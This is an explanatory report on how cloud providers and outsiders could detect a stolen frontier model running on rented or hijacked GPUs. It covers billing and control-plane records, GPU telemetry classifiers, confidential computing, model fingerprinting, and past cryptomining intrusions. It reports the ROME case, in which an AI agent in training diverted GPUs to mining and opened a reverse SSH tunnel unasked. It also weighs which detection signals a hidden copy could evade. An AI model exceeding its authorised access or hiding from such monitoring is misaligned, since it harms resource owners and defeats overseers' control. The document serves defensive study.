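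The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for the prompts the researchers tested, and they expect real leaks to be smaller. But they leave open whether a thief could design prompts that put many more tokens in doubt, and the largest model they tested is 1/35 the size of the one assumed here. The false-alarm rate also needs clarifying, because it is given as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. At a busy service, that difference would determine whether staff could investigate the alarms. The method is most convincing as a second barrier behind a cap on outgoing data. The cap stops fast theft, and verification limits what a thief can hide in the traffic the cap must allow.

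### What records each kind of host would hold

Once the weights have left the developer's systems, investigators depend on the records of whoever owns the machines running them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that many proposals for regulating AI computing rely on cloud providers to be "record keepers". How useful those records are depends partly on the kind of host.

| Host | Records it would normally have | Main difficulty for an investigator |
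|---|---|---|
| Large provider | Account and payment details, orders for machines, hours of use, network volumes | One GPU server looks like thousands of others |
| GPU specialist | Much the same, for far fewer customers | Running a large model is normal business there |
| Reseller | The customer's name and payments | The machine's own records are with another company |
| Hijacked machines | The victim's logins, keys and bills | Every record is in the victim's name |

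Renting eight GPUs from a large provider is no reason for suspicion, because AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google rent out H200s only in complete eight-chip servers, according to Jarvislabs. Payment is more informative. AWS charges for advance reservations at booking, so half a year on one B200 server would cost about $500,000 up front at the October prices. Even a customer using a false company name would leave a real payment that investigators could trace, along with the results of any identity check.

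A reseller's records identify the customer, but the hardware's owner, possibly in another country, may hold any telemetry that shows a large model is running, such as power draw. Online marketplaces for GPU time can scatter the evidence further. According to Jarvislabs, a marketplace quote comes from whichever individual host is cheapest that hour. A customer who stops and restarts may therefore leave a few hours of records with each of several small owners.

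How easily a hijacking can be detected depends largely on whether the intruder starts new servers or takes over existing ones. Starting new servers adds an order to the control plane's log and a charge to the victim's bill. If the victim has already paid for GPUs by the month, an intruder who uses them when they are idle adds nothing to the bill, and the GPU shortage makes them easier to get than new ones. The victim's engineers are then best placed to notice, because their jobs run slowly or they find the GPUs' memory full when it should be empty. If the machines are in the victim's own building, no cloud provider has records of them.

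## What can a cloud provider see of its customers' workloads?

A provider can see a good deal of the activity around a customer's machine but much less inside it. The surest way to recognise stolen weights would be to read the machine's memory and disks, but contracts, privacy law and encryption largely prevent this.

### Account and payment records

Under AWS's customer agreement of June 2026, a customer needs only a valid email address and form of payment to open an account. The agreement generally makes the customer responsible for everything that happens on the account, authorised or not, so a retailer is usually responsible for what an intruder does after hijacking its account.

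AWS's service terms also require customers to register with accurate details and to supply information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to check compliance with the agreement. An honest start-up can explain which model it runs and for whom, but AWS would need some other way to check the answer because a thief can lie.

In 2024, the US government proposed stricter identity checks for cloud customers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, American providers and their foreign resellers would have to collect enough information to form a reasonable belief about the true identity of each customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). This would make a shell company less useful to a thief, but would do little about hijacked accounts, because their records all identify the victim.

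Billing records reveal most about very large customers. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* observes that a customer with 20,000 linked H100s is probably not hosting an ordinary website, though it adds that avoiding false positives would take more detailed checks. A provider can infer far less from the rental of one eight-chip server. Providers are free to read their own billing records, but these identify the customer and the hardware, not the program.

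### Control-plane logs

The control plane records orders for machines, along with the time and the credentials used. These logs are most useful for detecting hijacked accounts, which, unlike newly opened ones, have a history to compare new orders with. If a retailer that has never rented a GPU suddenly orders an eight-GPU server in a region where it has no other machines, the provider can ask whether the order is genuine.

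AWS's contract leaves the company fairly free to examine these logs. AWS promises not to access or use "Your Content" except in certain cases, but the service terms exclude machine names, labels, permissions and similar management information from that category. Privacy law still applies where an entry identifies a person. The more serious limit is technical, because once a machine is running, its user can log in and start a program without going through the control plane. The log would record that the machine exists but not that someone has loaded a stolen model onto it.

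### Network and storage traffic

All data entering or leaving an AWS server passes through AWS's own hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards that handle networking and storage and are physically separate from the main board on which customers' programs run. A provider with this design can measure how much data a machine exchanges, when, and with which addresses, without accessing the machine. It can still measure the volume of traffic when encryption hides the contents.

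A rogue copy would probably be most conspicuous on the network when it arrived, because its output would be tiny compared with the 1.05 TB weights file assumed earlier. At 10,000 tokens a second, the rate at which it could pay for eight B200s, and about four bytes per token, it would send out about 3.5 GB of text a day and take about ten months to match the size of the file. The storage cards would also register a very large read each time the inference software loaded the weights.

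Honest customers also transfer in a large amount of data when they download a large open-weight model to serve. The source of the data might help a provider distinguish these customers from those running stolen weights, since a public model library is a more ordinary source than an unknown server, but companies also move their own private models between providers. A large transfer is therefore a reason to look at other evidence.

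### Power and GPU telemetry

GPUs constantly measure their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari tested how much these measurements reveal about a workload. Once a second, they read nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Reading the counters doesn't noticeably slow the workload and doesn't expose code, weights or text.

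The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), then classified each window as training or not.

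The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of runs it had not seen before. It caught 98.9% of the training runs (its recall) and mislabelled 3.06% of the other runs as training (its false-positive rate). It can distinguish training from inference because training includes a step that inference lacks. After calculating an answer, a model in training works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the answer.

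The researchers also disguised training as other work, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. They designed the hardest disguises using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. When the classifier had not been trained on one of these disguises, it detected between 43% and 87% of the training hidden that way, depending on the type of disguise.

Some of the study's other limits matter more for a shared cloud. Rahman and Tajdari tested only single servers with at most eight GPUs, all from NVIDIA. They did not test inference for many users at once, which many other customers in a rogue copy's cloud would be running. They also assume the counter readings are genuine. A customer who rents a whole GPU server usually controls the operating system that reads the counters, so the provider may have to rely on data from the suspect's own software.

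A provider can avoid that problem by measuring the GPU's electric current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second samples. Using 930 recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Someone could forge a software counter without changing the workload, but to disguise the workload from the probe they would have to change how the GPU ran, which would slow the work down.

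Gargiulo and Kulp had in mind a regulator, who would need permission to install probes in someone else's data centre. A cloud provider owns the servers, so it could install the probes without asking its customers. But the experiment used a single GPU and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, far smaller than the model assumed here. Nobody has shown that the method works across thousands of servers.

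Power readings for a whole building are much less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that these readings would be ineffective where non-AI work that uses a lot of power runs in the same data centre, as it often does in a shared cloud. It recommends building AI data centres separately, partly for this reason.

Research on less trustworthy hardware is at an earlier stage. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that could indicate real GPU activity even if neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. These measurements would help establish that a chip is busy, which is rarely in dispute for a rented GPU server.

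Even perfect telemetry of this kind would not identify a rogue copy. The classifiers detect training, but a rogue copy would mostly do inference, as many paying customers do. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly label the copy "not training", as it would any legitimate chatbot. It might flag the copy if the thief trained the model further, for example to remove its caution, but legitimate customers also adapt their models.

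Telemetry is more useful for checking whether a customer's machines are behaving as usual. If a film studio rents GPUs for rendering and their power draw starts to look like language-model inference, the studio may have a new AI project or an intruder, and the provider can find out which by asking the studio.

### One rogue copy among 100,000 workloads

Suppose someone did build a detector for rogue copies, and it had the same error rates as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. A provider runs it over 100,000 workloads, one of which is a rogue copy. The detector will very probably find the copy, since it catches 98.9% of them. It will also flag 3.06% of the 99,999 innocent workloads, which is about 3,060 customers' work. The chance that any given alarm is right is

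0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 3,060) ≈ 0.03%,

or about 1 in 3,100. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one person would need about a year and a half to work through them all.

The result is consistent with the detector's 98% accuracy because accuracy doesn't reflect how rare the target is. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, about 97% of the alarms were right, mainly because well over half of the runs were training. The same detector is almost useless by itself when only one workload in 100,000 is a target.

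Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. Several detectors with these error rates could each measure something different, with an alarm sounding only when all of them flag the same workload. If their errors are independent, each additional detector removes about 97% of the remaining false alarms and reduces the chance of catching the stolen copy by only about 1%.

| Detectors that must agree | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching the copy | Chance that an alarm is right |
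|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,060 | 98.9% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 94 | 97.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 96.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 95.7% | 92% |

Combining detectors removes fewer false alarms when they flag the same innocent customers. For example, a start-up might open an account, download a very large model and immediately begin running inference day and night. It would trigger alarms on account age, network traffic and GPU activity, all for the same innocent reason. If half of the customers wrongly flagged by the first detector also triggered the second, 1,530 false alarms would remain, compared with 94 if the detectors' errors were independent. Running one detector twice would not solve this problem, because a workload that resembles a rogue copy today will probably resemble one tomorrow.

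A provider can also narrow the set of workloads before running the detector. Suppose a developer reports a theft and gives the date, and the provider finds from its control-plane log that only 500 workloads use eight-GPU servers started since then. If the copy is among them, the original detector would raise about 15 false alarms, few enough for staff to contact the customers in a day, and an alarm would be right 6% of the time. The theft date makes the log useful, although it looked uninformative when the provider had no particular suspicion.

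Without such a tip, the provider needs a signal that innocent customers almost never trigger. A match with the stolen weights would be one, but the provider would have to look inside the machine to check for it.

### Memory and disks

AWS has designed its servers so that its own staff can't look inside. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the hosts, read customers' memory or read data on encrypted disks. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS accepts that, as a result, engineers can't always diagnose a rare fault on the live machine and may have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. The security firm NCC Group has examined the design, and AWS refers customers to the firm's report.

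The protection extends to data that customers send to GPUs. According to AWS, it is always on, and customers don't have to request it or change their programs. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of the company's stated aims is for the infrastructure operator to be unable to access AI data such as model weights. Developers that rent AWS machines have good reason to want this, because it removes one route by which an insider could steal their models, but it also protects anyone who runs stolen weights on AWS.

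AWS's customer agreement allows it more access than its technology does. Under the agreement, AWS may access content when necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. A court could therefore order AWS to examine a suspect machine without forcing it to break the contract. However, AWS would have no tool for doing so. It wrote the software, so it could presumably build one, but it would have to withdraw a promise that all its customers rely on.

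Privacy law also limits what a provider may inspect. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that stores personal data on a customer's behalf may generally process it only on that customer's instructions. A model's weights are not obviously personal data, but a provider searching a hijacked retailer's disks for them would also be searching its shoppers' records. AWS's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* presents the lack of operator access as part of how customers can comply with GDPR.

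Google takes a different approach with its Virtual Machine Threat Detection service. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the hypervisor reads the memory of a running virtual machine without pausing it. The service scans each machine when it starts and every 30 minutes afterwards. It compares pages of memory (small, fixed-size blocks) with those of known cryptocurrency-mining programs and looks for patterns typical of such programs. At least once a day, it also makes a temporary copy of the machine's disk and searches the copy for known malware. Because the scanner runs outside the machine, malware inside has difficulty interfering with it.

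Google's service shows that a large provider can routinely search customers' memory for known content, but it would need some extensions to find stolen weights. The disk scan examines executable files, and a weights file is not executable. The documentation also describes scanning the machine's ordinary memory, not the GPU memory that holds the weights during inference. Weights usually pass through ordinary memory on their way to the GPU, so a scan might catch them there, but only if it ran during the transfer or some of the data remained afterward.

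VM Threat Detection is part of a security product that customers subscribe to, and Google introduced it as an opt-in service, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. This suits a company worried about intruders in its own account, but a thief who opens an account to run a stolen model has no reason to subscribe. The service also does not cover machines with Arm processors or disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. The financial guarantee attached to it, Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, also excludes Windows machines and those managed with Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run AI services.

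A scanner that works from the hypervisor cannot inspect rented bare-metal servers, because these servers come without the provider's hypervisor.

### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or a network but not while a program is using it, because the processor has to work on the unencrypted data. Confidential computing closes most of that gap by having the processor encrypt data as it moves out to memory and decrypt it on the way back, using keys that the hypervisor can't read. Google's scanner cannot work on virtual machines protected this way, which Google calls Confidential VMs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer similar protection for AI work.

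AWS uses the term more broadly, to cover both memory encryption and the lack of operator access described above. Customers can also shut out their own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to set up a machine that even the account's administrators can't enter. If an intruder hijacked an account and ran a stolen model on such a machine, the account's owner might be no more able than AWS to inspect it.

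Banks and hospitals use these protections for good reasons, and a provider that treated encryption as suspicious would mostly flag them. The same technology can also provide evidence through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software that the machine has loaded. An outsider can check the signature without reading the memory. A provider could require customers who rent large GPU servers to use attestation to prove that they are running the model they declared.

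Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this in which the protected hardware calculates a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Inspectors could compare hashes to confirm that a developer has deployed the same model they evaluated. Writing in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the method was nearly ready and estimated that it would take one to four years, but they were unsure whether existing AI chips were secure enough against a determined government.

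### Recognising a particular model

The simplest way to recognise a stolen model would be for its developer to give providers the hash of the weights file. Providers could compare it with the hashes of files on customers' disks, and a match would be nearly conclusive. Sharing the hash would reveal almost nothing about the model, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

A hash of the whole file, however, matches only an exact copy. Compressing the weights, training the model further or saving it in another format changes the hash, and people who run open-weight models do these things every day without meaning to hide anything. The developer could instead supply hashes of many small pieces of the file, some of which would still match if only part of the file had changed. Divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, the 1.05 TB file has about 256 million pages, and hashes of a few thousand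 would be enough to identify an unaltered copy in memory, provided that the software laid out the data in the same way. Compression changes nearly every piece, so finding a compressed copy would require a looser comparison. To make that comparison possible, the developer would have to reveal more about the weights or send its own staff or software to carry it out.

Attestation has the same problem. A provider could keep lists of hashes for stolen and public models, but many honest customers run private models that appear on neither list. An altered copy of a stolen model would also be on neither list, so it would look like another private model.

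A model's answers can also identify it, even after some changes to the file. Rinberg and colleagues' method for catching hidden data in a developer's own traffic calculates how likely a given model was to produce a given text. A developer could use the same calculation to test whether a suspect's answers came from its model, without handing over the weights. It would need the questions as well as the answers, and enough of both to rule out similar models. A model trained on the original's answers would be especially hard to rule out. The cloud provider normally sees only encrypted traffic, so someone would have to get the text by using the suspect's service, if it has one, or through a legal order to the customer.

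Telemetry might narrow the search when the provider can see neither files nor text. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system, WAVE, that distinguished families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its detailed measurements make a workload take at least 13 times as long, so no provider could run it on paying customers all the time. Gargiulo and Kulp cite laboratory attacks that recovered the structure of a neural network from a chip's physical emissions. In principle, a provider could record a known model's power draw and look for similar traces elsewhere. The developer would have to supply a recording of its model running on the same type of hardware, and perhaps secret details of its design. An honest customer's model with a similar design might produce a similar trace and cause a false alarm.

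All of these methods also require the developer to know of or suspect a theft. The developer could register its hashes with providers in advance, but the tests that use its answers or reference recordings need its help during the search.

### Why every copy matters

Scher and Thiergart studied how governments could check that other countries were keeping to agreements about AI. Some agreements would govern how people use a model, for instance by requiring that certain safeguards always run beside it. To verify such a rule, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that the safeguards apply to each one, because a single unknown copy is enough to defeat the rule.

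They therefore think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a small number of closely watched data centres, with security strong enough to stop insiders from removing them. Once someone has stolen the weights, that approach has failed, and the search has to cover every place a copy could run. No single provider can do this, because each sees only its own customers.

Finding one stolen copy can be much easier than finding all of them. Suppose that providers with a perfect detector control 90% of suitable computing capacity, and that ten copies are running in places chosen at random. The providers will almost certainly find at least one copy, but the chance that all ten are running on their capacity is only 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). Partial coverage is therefore better for detecting a theft than for confirming that every copy is gone.

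Scher and Thiergart also consider restricting the chips themselves to run only approved models. They estimate that this would take two to six years to develop, and think it might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than 64 leading chips. The copy assumed here needs eight, so the restrictions would also have to cover small clusters, including those that no cloud provider owns.

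## How have other hidden workloads in clouds been found?

Investigators have dealt with many programs that run in clouds without permission, though no publicly known case involves a stolen frontier model. The usual example is cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do repetitive arithmetic to earn digital money. Like a rogue copy, a miner needs a lot of computing power for as long as possible, and criminals often prefer to use someone else's.

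### A miner in a training run

One recent case involved ROME, an open-source AI agent model for programming and similar work. *Let It Flow* (2025), by Weixun Wang and colleagues on an Alibaba-affiliated team, is its technical report. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks in a sandbox, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that scored well.

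Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured outbound filter or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

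The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs of those episodes contained the commands that caused it. The agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside computer send commands back through it. Firewalls that block only incoming connections don't stop such a tunnel. The agent had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

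The firewall alerts alone did not identify the agent as the cause; as in the Hugging Face incident, that took records from both ends. If a stolen model ran in a hijacked account, the provider could ask the victim for similar records of its own jobs, but if the thief had rented the servers, only the thief would have those records.

The first warning did not come from the team's training curves, the graphs that engineers use to follow a model's progress, even though mining was taking GPUs away from the training. This is some evidence that people do not always notice when their GPUs are doing something else. It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because the report gives no date, duration or cost for the incident, and the agent may have taken only a small share of the GPUs.

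It is also unclear which model was responsible. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* names ROME. The technical report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data, and the team used several other models to generate such data. A later, milder statement on X, apparently from Alibaba, said that a model investigating high processor use on a server had simulated a miner in an isolated sandbox, with no effect outside it. This is hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an external address. The agent's motive is therefore uncertain, but the evidence about detection is better because the report explains how the team traced the traffic.

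### Miners in hijacked accounts

More often, a person installs the miner. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign against AWS customers that began on 2 November 2025. The intruders had stolen credentials with nearly full administrator rights. They checked how many machines each account could start, and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They set up groups that could each grow to 999 machines, some made up of GPU and other AI machines, and then used up the rest of the account's quota. They also turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so victims had to turn it off before they could remove the miners.

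AWS's engineers identified the campaign when they noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts. A provider can make that comparison, whereas each customer sees only its own account. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, also raised alarms within individual accounts because someone was using the credentials from an unfamiliar network and location to make requests unusual for those accounts, and because the new machines were contacting addresses known for mining. Customers who had turned on monitoring inside their machines could also get an alert when a mining program started.

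AWS says it quickly alerted customers, but doesn't say how long the attackers went undetected or give a total loss. According to The Hacker News (2025), AWS first detected the activity on 2 November, the same day AWS gives as the start of the campaign. If both dates are right, the first detection took less than a day. But a provider can only date the start of a campaign from the traces it has found. The software package that installed the miners dates from 29 October, so there may have been earlier victims.

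A customer who misses the alerts may learn about a miner from the bill. In older attacks on Alibaba Cloud customers, Trend Micro found malware that removed the machine's security software before that software could raise an alarm. If the customer had turned on automatic scaling, the cloud added machines to meet the miner's demand, and the customer had probably run up extra charges before the bill arrived. A customer who reads only the monthly invoice could take a month to notice. No one appears to have published a count of how often the bill is the first sign of an intruder.

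Intruders can also break in through software flaws, without an account's credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes criminals installing miners within about 48 hours of the public disclosure of a flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. In the second half of 2025, flaws in customers' software accounted for 44.5% of the initial break-ins Google recorded on its cloud, and weak or missing credentials for 27.2%. Google cautions that these figures cover only some of the activity it observed. An intruder who gets in through a flaw can take over a machine that is already running, which would avoid two of the signals that helped AWS, an unusual sign-in to the account and an order for new machines.

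### Stolen access to AI models

The intruders described earlier who run AI models at a victim's expense leave different evidence because the provider already hosts the models, so no new machine has to appear in the account. In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig described an early case in which intruders stole cloud credentials through a vulnerable web application and tried to reach models on ten hosted AI services. They meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid.

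On 28 November 2025, Sysdig observed an intruder who had found an AWS customer's credentials in publicly readable storage. The intruder gained administrator rights in less than ten minutes, moved through 19 identities (users and roles, each with its own permissions) in the account and used the account to run AI models.

Red Sky Alliance points out that a request to a model made with stolen but valid credentials looks the same as a legitimate one to the service that receives it. As with orders for new machines, the defender has to compare each request with the customer's past behaviour.

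The cost can also be easy to notice. Red Sky Alliance cites research that estimates an intruder could run up charges of over $46,000 a day on a victim's account by using an older Claude model. A spending alert set to catch charges of that size might miss a rogue copy, which would add far less to the bill.

### GPU clusters left open to the internet

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that targeted the kind of hardware a stolen model would need. Both authors work at Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks. The targeted machines ran Ray, open-source software that divides AI work among a cluster of computers. Ray's developers intend it for closed networks, and anyone who can reach the part that accepts jobs can submit one without logging in. Many owners leave that part reachable from the internet anyway. Oligo counted more than 230,000 exposed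 Ray servers, but intruders had compromised only some of them, and others were decoys set up to attract attackers.

The intruders submitted mining jobs as a legitimate user would, and looked particularly for clusters with NVIDIA GPUs. They often limited the miner to about 60% of the available processing power and disguised it as ordinary system software. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while something was using 23.9 GB of GPU memory. A reading from the GPUs themselves would have shown an engineer that their memory was in use.

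An outside company, Oligo, found the campaign. In early November 2025, it noticed that some of its customers used Ray and decided to look again at exposed clusters. Those customers were not affected, but the dashboards of other clusters listed the intruders' jobs, and the intruders kept their code in a public repository. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign could have been active since September 2024, about 14 months earlier. They don't show that any single cluster was compromised for that long, so 14 months is not an estimate of typical dwell time.

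They give no total loss either, but they put the rent of an A100, an older data-centre GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that rate, a victim who lost the use of eight would lose $576 to $768 of computing a day. Rival criminal groups also stopped each other's miners and legitimate programs to free up processors, so some victims lost their own work. A stolen model on one of these clusters would have had to compete with these groups for processors.

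### How long intruders stay

The broadest figures on dwell time cover all kinds of intrusion, inside and outside clouds. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both cyber espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

Some intruders stayed much longer. According to Google Cloud, an Iran-linked group kept its access to one victim for over two years and took nearly a terabyte of data, about the size of the weights file assumed earlier. A group with links to China went undetected for at least 18 months on servers that manage virtual machines. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median largely to long espionage and North Korean operations. It also says that intruders often stay hidden on devices at the edge of a network,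 which typically lack standard telemetry. A stolen model would be similarly hard to detect on a GPU server that nobody monitors.

If a stolen model ran on eight B200s in a hijacked account, the victim would pay between $26,000 and $38,000 over 14 days, or between $220,000 and $330,000 over 122 days. A large company might pay the smaller sum without investigating, but would be more likely to investigate the larger one.

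The espionage figures may overstate how long a rogue copy could stay hidden, though. In the second half of 2025, intruders were after data in 73% of the cloud-related cases Mandiant handled. Someone stealing documents can stay inactive for weeks between visits, while a model in use occupies GPUs and adds to the bill every hour. The miners, on the other hand, were mostly criminals who could lose a machine and move on to the next, whereas someone who had stolen a frontier model would have more reason to be careful.

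### What a rogue copy would do differently

| What gave other intruders away | Case | Would a rogue copy do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with known mining addresses | AWS campaign | No, unless it also mined |
| Probing other machines on the network | ROME | Only if its agents looked for other systems to enter |
| Credentials used from an unfamiliar place | AWS campaign | Possibly in a hijacked account, not in one it paid for |
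| Many new machines at once | AWS campaign | One server is enough for one copy |
| The same techniques in several accounts | AWS campaign | Only if it hijacked several |
| GPU memory in use on a supposedly idle cluster | Ray clusters | Yes, if the model stayed loaded on hijacked GPUs |

Mining is easy to recognise partly because of how miners get paid. They usually join a pool, a service that divides the work among many computers and shares out the proceeds, so each machine has to stay in contact with the pool. Defenders keep lists of the pools' addresses. A stolen model has no equivalent of a pool, and its users could connect from anywhere. If it answered them over an encrypted web connection, its traffic would look like that of many legitimate services.

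Its agents' traffic could still look suspicious. The firewall in the ROME case flagged attempts to reach internal machines as well as apparent mining. An agent that attacked other companies from the provider's network might trigger similar alarms. A model that only wrote text or software for its owner would give the firewall much less to detect.

A miner also earns more the harder its chips work, so it has a financial reason to run them at full capacity. A rogue copy may have little to do for hours and draw much less power. Its memory use is harder to hide, because the weights have to stay loaded in GPU memory if the model is to answer promptly. On eight B200s, the weights alone of the 1.05 TB model assumed earlier would fill 68% of the memory. The copy could free the memory between tasks, but would then have to reload the whole file each time.

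A server's owner is also more likely to notice a stolen model than mining, because the model ties up hardware the owner probably wants to use. Mining divides easily into small pieces, so it can run on spare capacity in thousands of ordinary machines, and losing one machine makes little difference. The stolen model needs all eight GPUs in the server at once, which would interfere with the owner's own jobs, and few companies leave such a server idle for long during a GPU shortage.

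The ROME and Ray cases show that organizations can still overlook mining on GPUs they rent or own. In both cases, the mining programs could share the hardware with legitimate work, which would be much harder for a large model. On balance, a stolen model would be hard to hide on a server in regular use and much easier to hide on one that is forgotten or badly monitored.

These methods don't help much against a thief who rents the server. In the AWS, Sysdig and Ray cases, intruders used other people's accounts or machines, and the signals came from differences between the intruder's behaviour and the owner's. The ROME team owned its account, but the agent's activity conflicted with the team's wishes, and the team helped to explain it. A thief who pays for their own account wants the activity on it, so there is no such mismatch to detect.

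### The cases nobody has found

Published dwell times cover only the intrusions that somebody found, so they may understate how long intruders typically stay. Suppose 100 intrusions begin on the same day. Defenders find 40 after 10 days and 10 more after 100 days, but never find the other 50. The median dwell time of the known cases is 10 days, even though half of the intruders are still there. The median would be the same if 5 or 500 intrusions were never found.

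Google Cloud thinks the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. But discovering a two-year-old intrusion also raises the median, so it could rise at first because defenders are getting better at detecting old cases.

The sample also favours the kinds of intrusion that defenders already know how to recognise. For example, a tool with a list of mining addresses finds miners that use those addresses. Security companies publish what their tools and researchers find, and a victim who pays the bill and changes the password may never be counted. Even a published case can go largely unnoticed for months. The ROME report dates from December 2025, but the incident reached a wider audience only in March 2026, through coverage such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

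These cases are therefore good evidence that providers can quickly find noisy intruders in hijacked accounts, but much weaker evidence that they would find a quiet one. A stolen model that started running in July 2025, hidden as well as the China-linked group was for 18 months, could still be running undiscovered in December 2026.

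## Who besides the host provider could find a rogue copy?

Outsiders may notice a copy that its host overlooks. Researchers could find traces of it in public data, companies it deals with or attacks could report it, and a regulator could compare several providers' records. None of them can search the cloud itself, so they depend on what the copy does where others can see it or on what providers tell them.

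### Traces in public view

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether open-source intelligence could detect AI systems operating outside human control. Open-source intelligence is the systematic use of publicly available information, such as website registrations, company filings and social media posts. The team, working for the non-profit Arcadia Impact, spent 12 weeks on the project and interviewed 14 people from fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and weapons non-proliferation.

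The study describes two threats. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources, as a rogue copy might. In the second, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access to important systems, and the agent gradually goes beyond what it was authorised to do. The team thinks the second is more urgent because existing models could already do it, and much of the study's advice therefore concerns agents whose location is already known. The study also leaves out AI that people deliberately use to do harm, such as a stolen model run by a criminal, though such a copy could leave many of the same traces.

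The team lists 12 traces and rates how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The last column below shows how each trace applies to a copy that runs its own weights on rented or hijacked servers.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Would a rogue copy leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users that show manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High | Only if it talks to the public |
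| Work far beyond what the task needs | High | High | Only where someone sees the work |
| Traffic to commercial inference services | Medium | High | Not necessarily |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Only if it answers to someone |
| Unexpected connections or replication across infrastructure | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Yes, if it spreads |
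| Purchasing records and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Unlikely |
| Public code changes and leaked keys | High | Medium | Only if it works on public code |
| Reports to AI incident databases | High | Medium | Only if someone notices it |
| Weak security at software suppliers | Medium | Medium | No, but it may show where one could get in |
| Habitual choices of web addresses or cloud providers | Medium | Medium | Possibly |
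| Odd sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium | Yes, but mostly in private logs |
| Activity at a pace no human keeps | Medium | Low | Yes, but easy to disguise |

Nobody has checked these ratings against a real case, because none has been confirmed. The interviewees were also cautious, and one engineer who had worked on intrusion detection said of automatic alarms for unusual behaviour that "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody has a known rogue copy to describe. One interviewee suggested that an agent might repair the flaw it used to enter a machine, to keep others out. The team considers this unusual for human intruders, but criminals who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines have also done it to shut out rivals.

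Replication across infrastructure is the trace closest to this scenario. Researchers can look for it in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and in records of past internet address lookups and of who hosts which address. These sources might show that a new service had appeared at a provider, but not which model it was running. A copy that made only outgoing connections might not appear in them at all. Elsewhere in the study, the team says that existing methods are enough to monitor replication without help from developers or intelligence agencies, but the low rating seems the sounder judgement.

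Regulatory access would help because a regulator could combine records from several providers. For example, it might find that one firm had opened similar accounts at four providers in a week, though each provider saw only one new customer. Bollinger and colleagues also propose an international monitoring body, independent of developers, that would start with public data and philanthropic money. They also propose a database to which people who run agents on their own machines could send logs. A malicious operator would not contribute, as they point out, but the owner of a hijacked server might.

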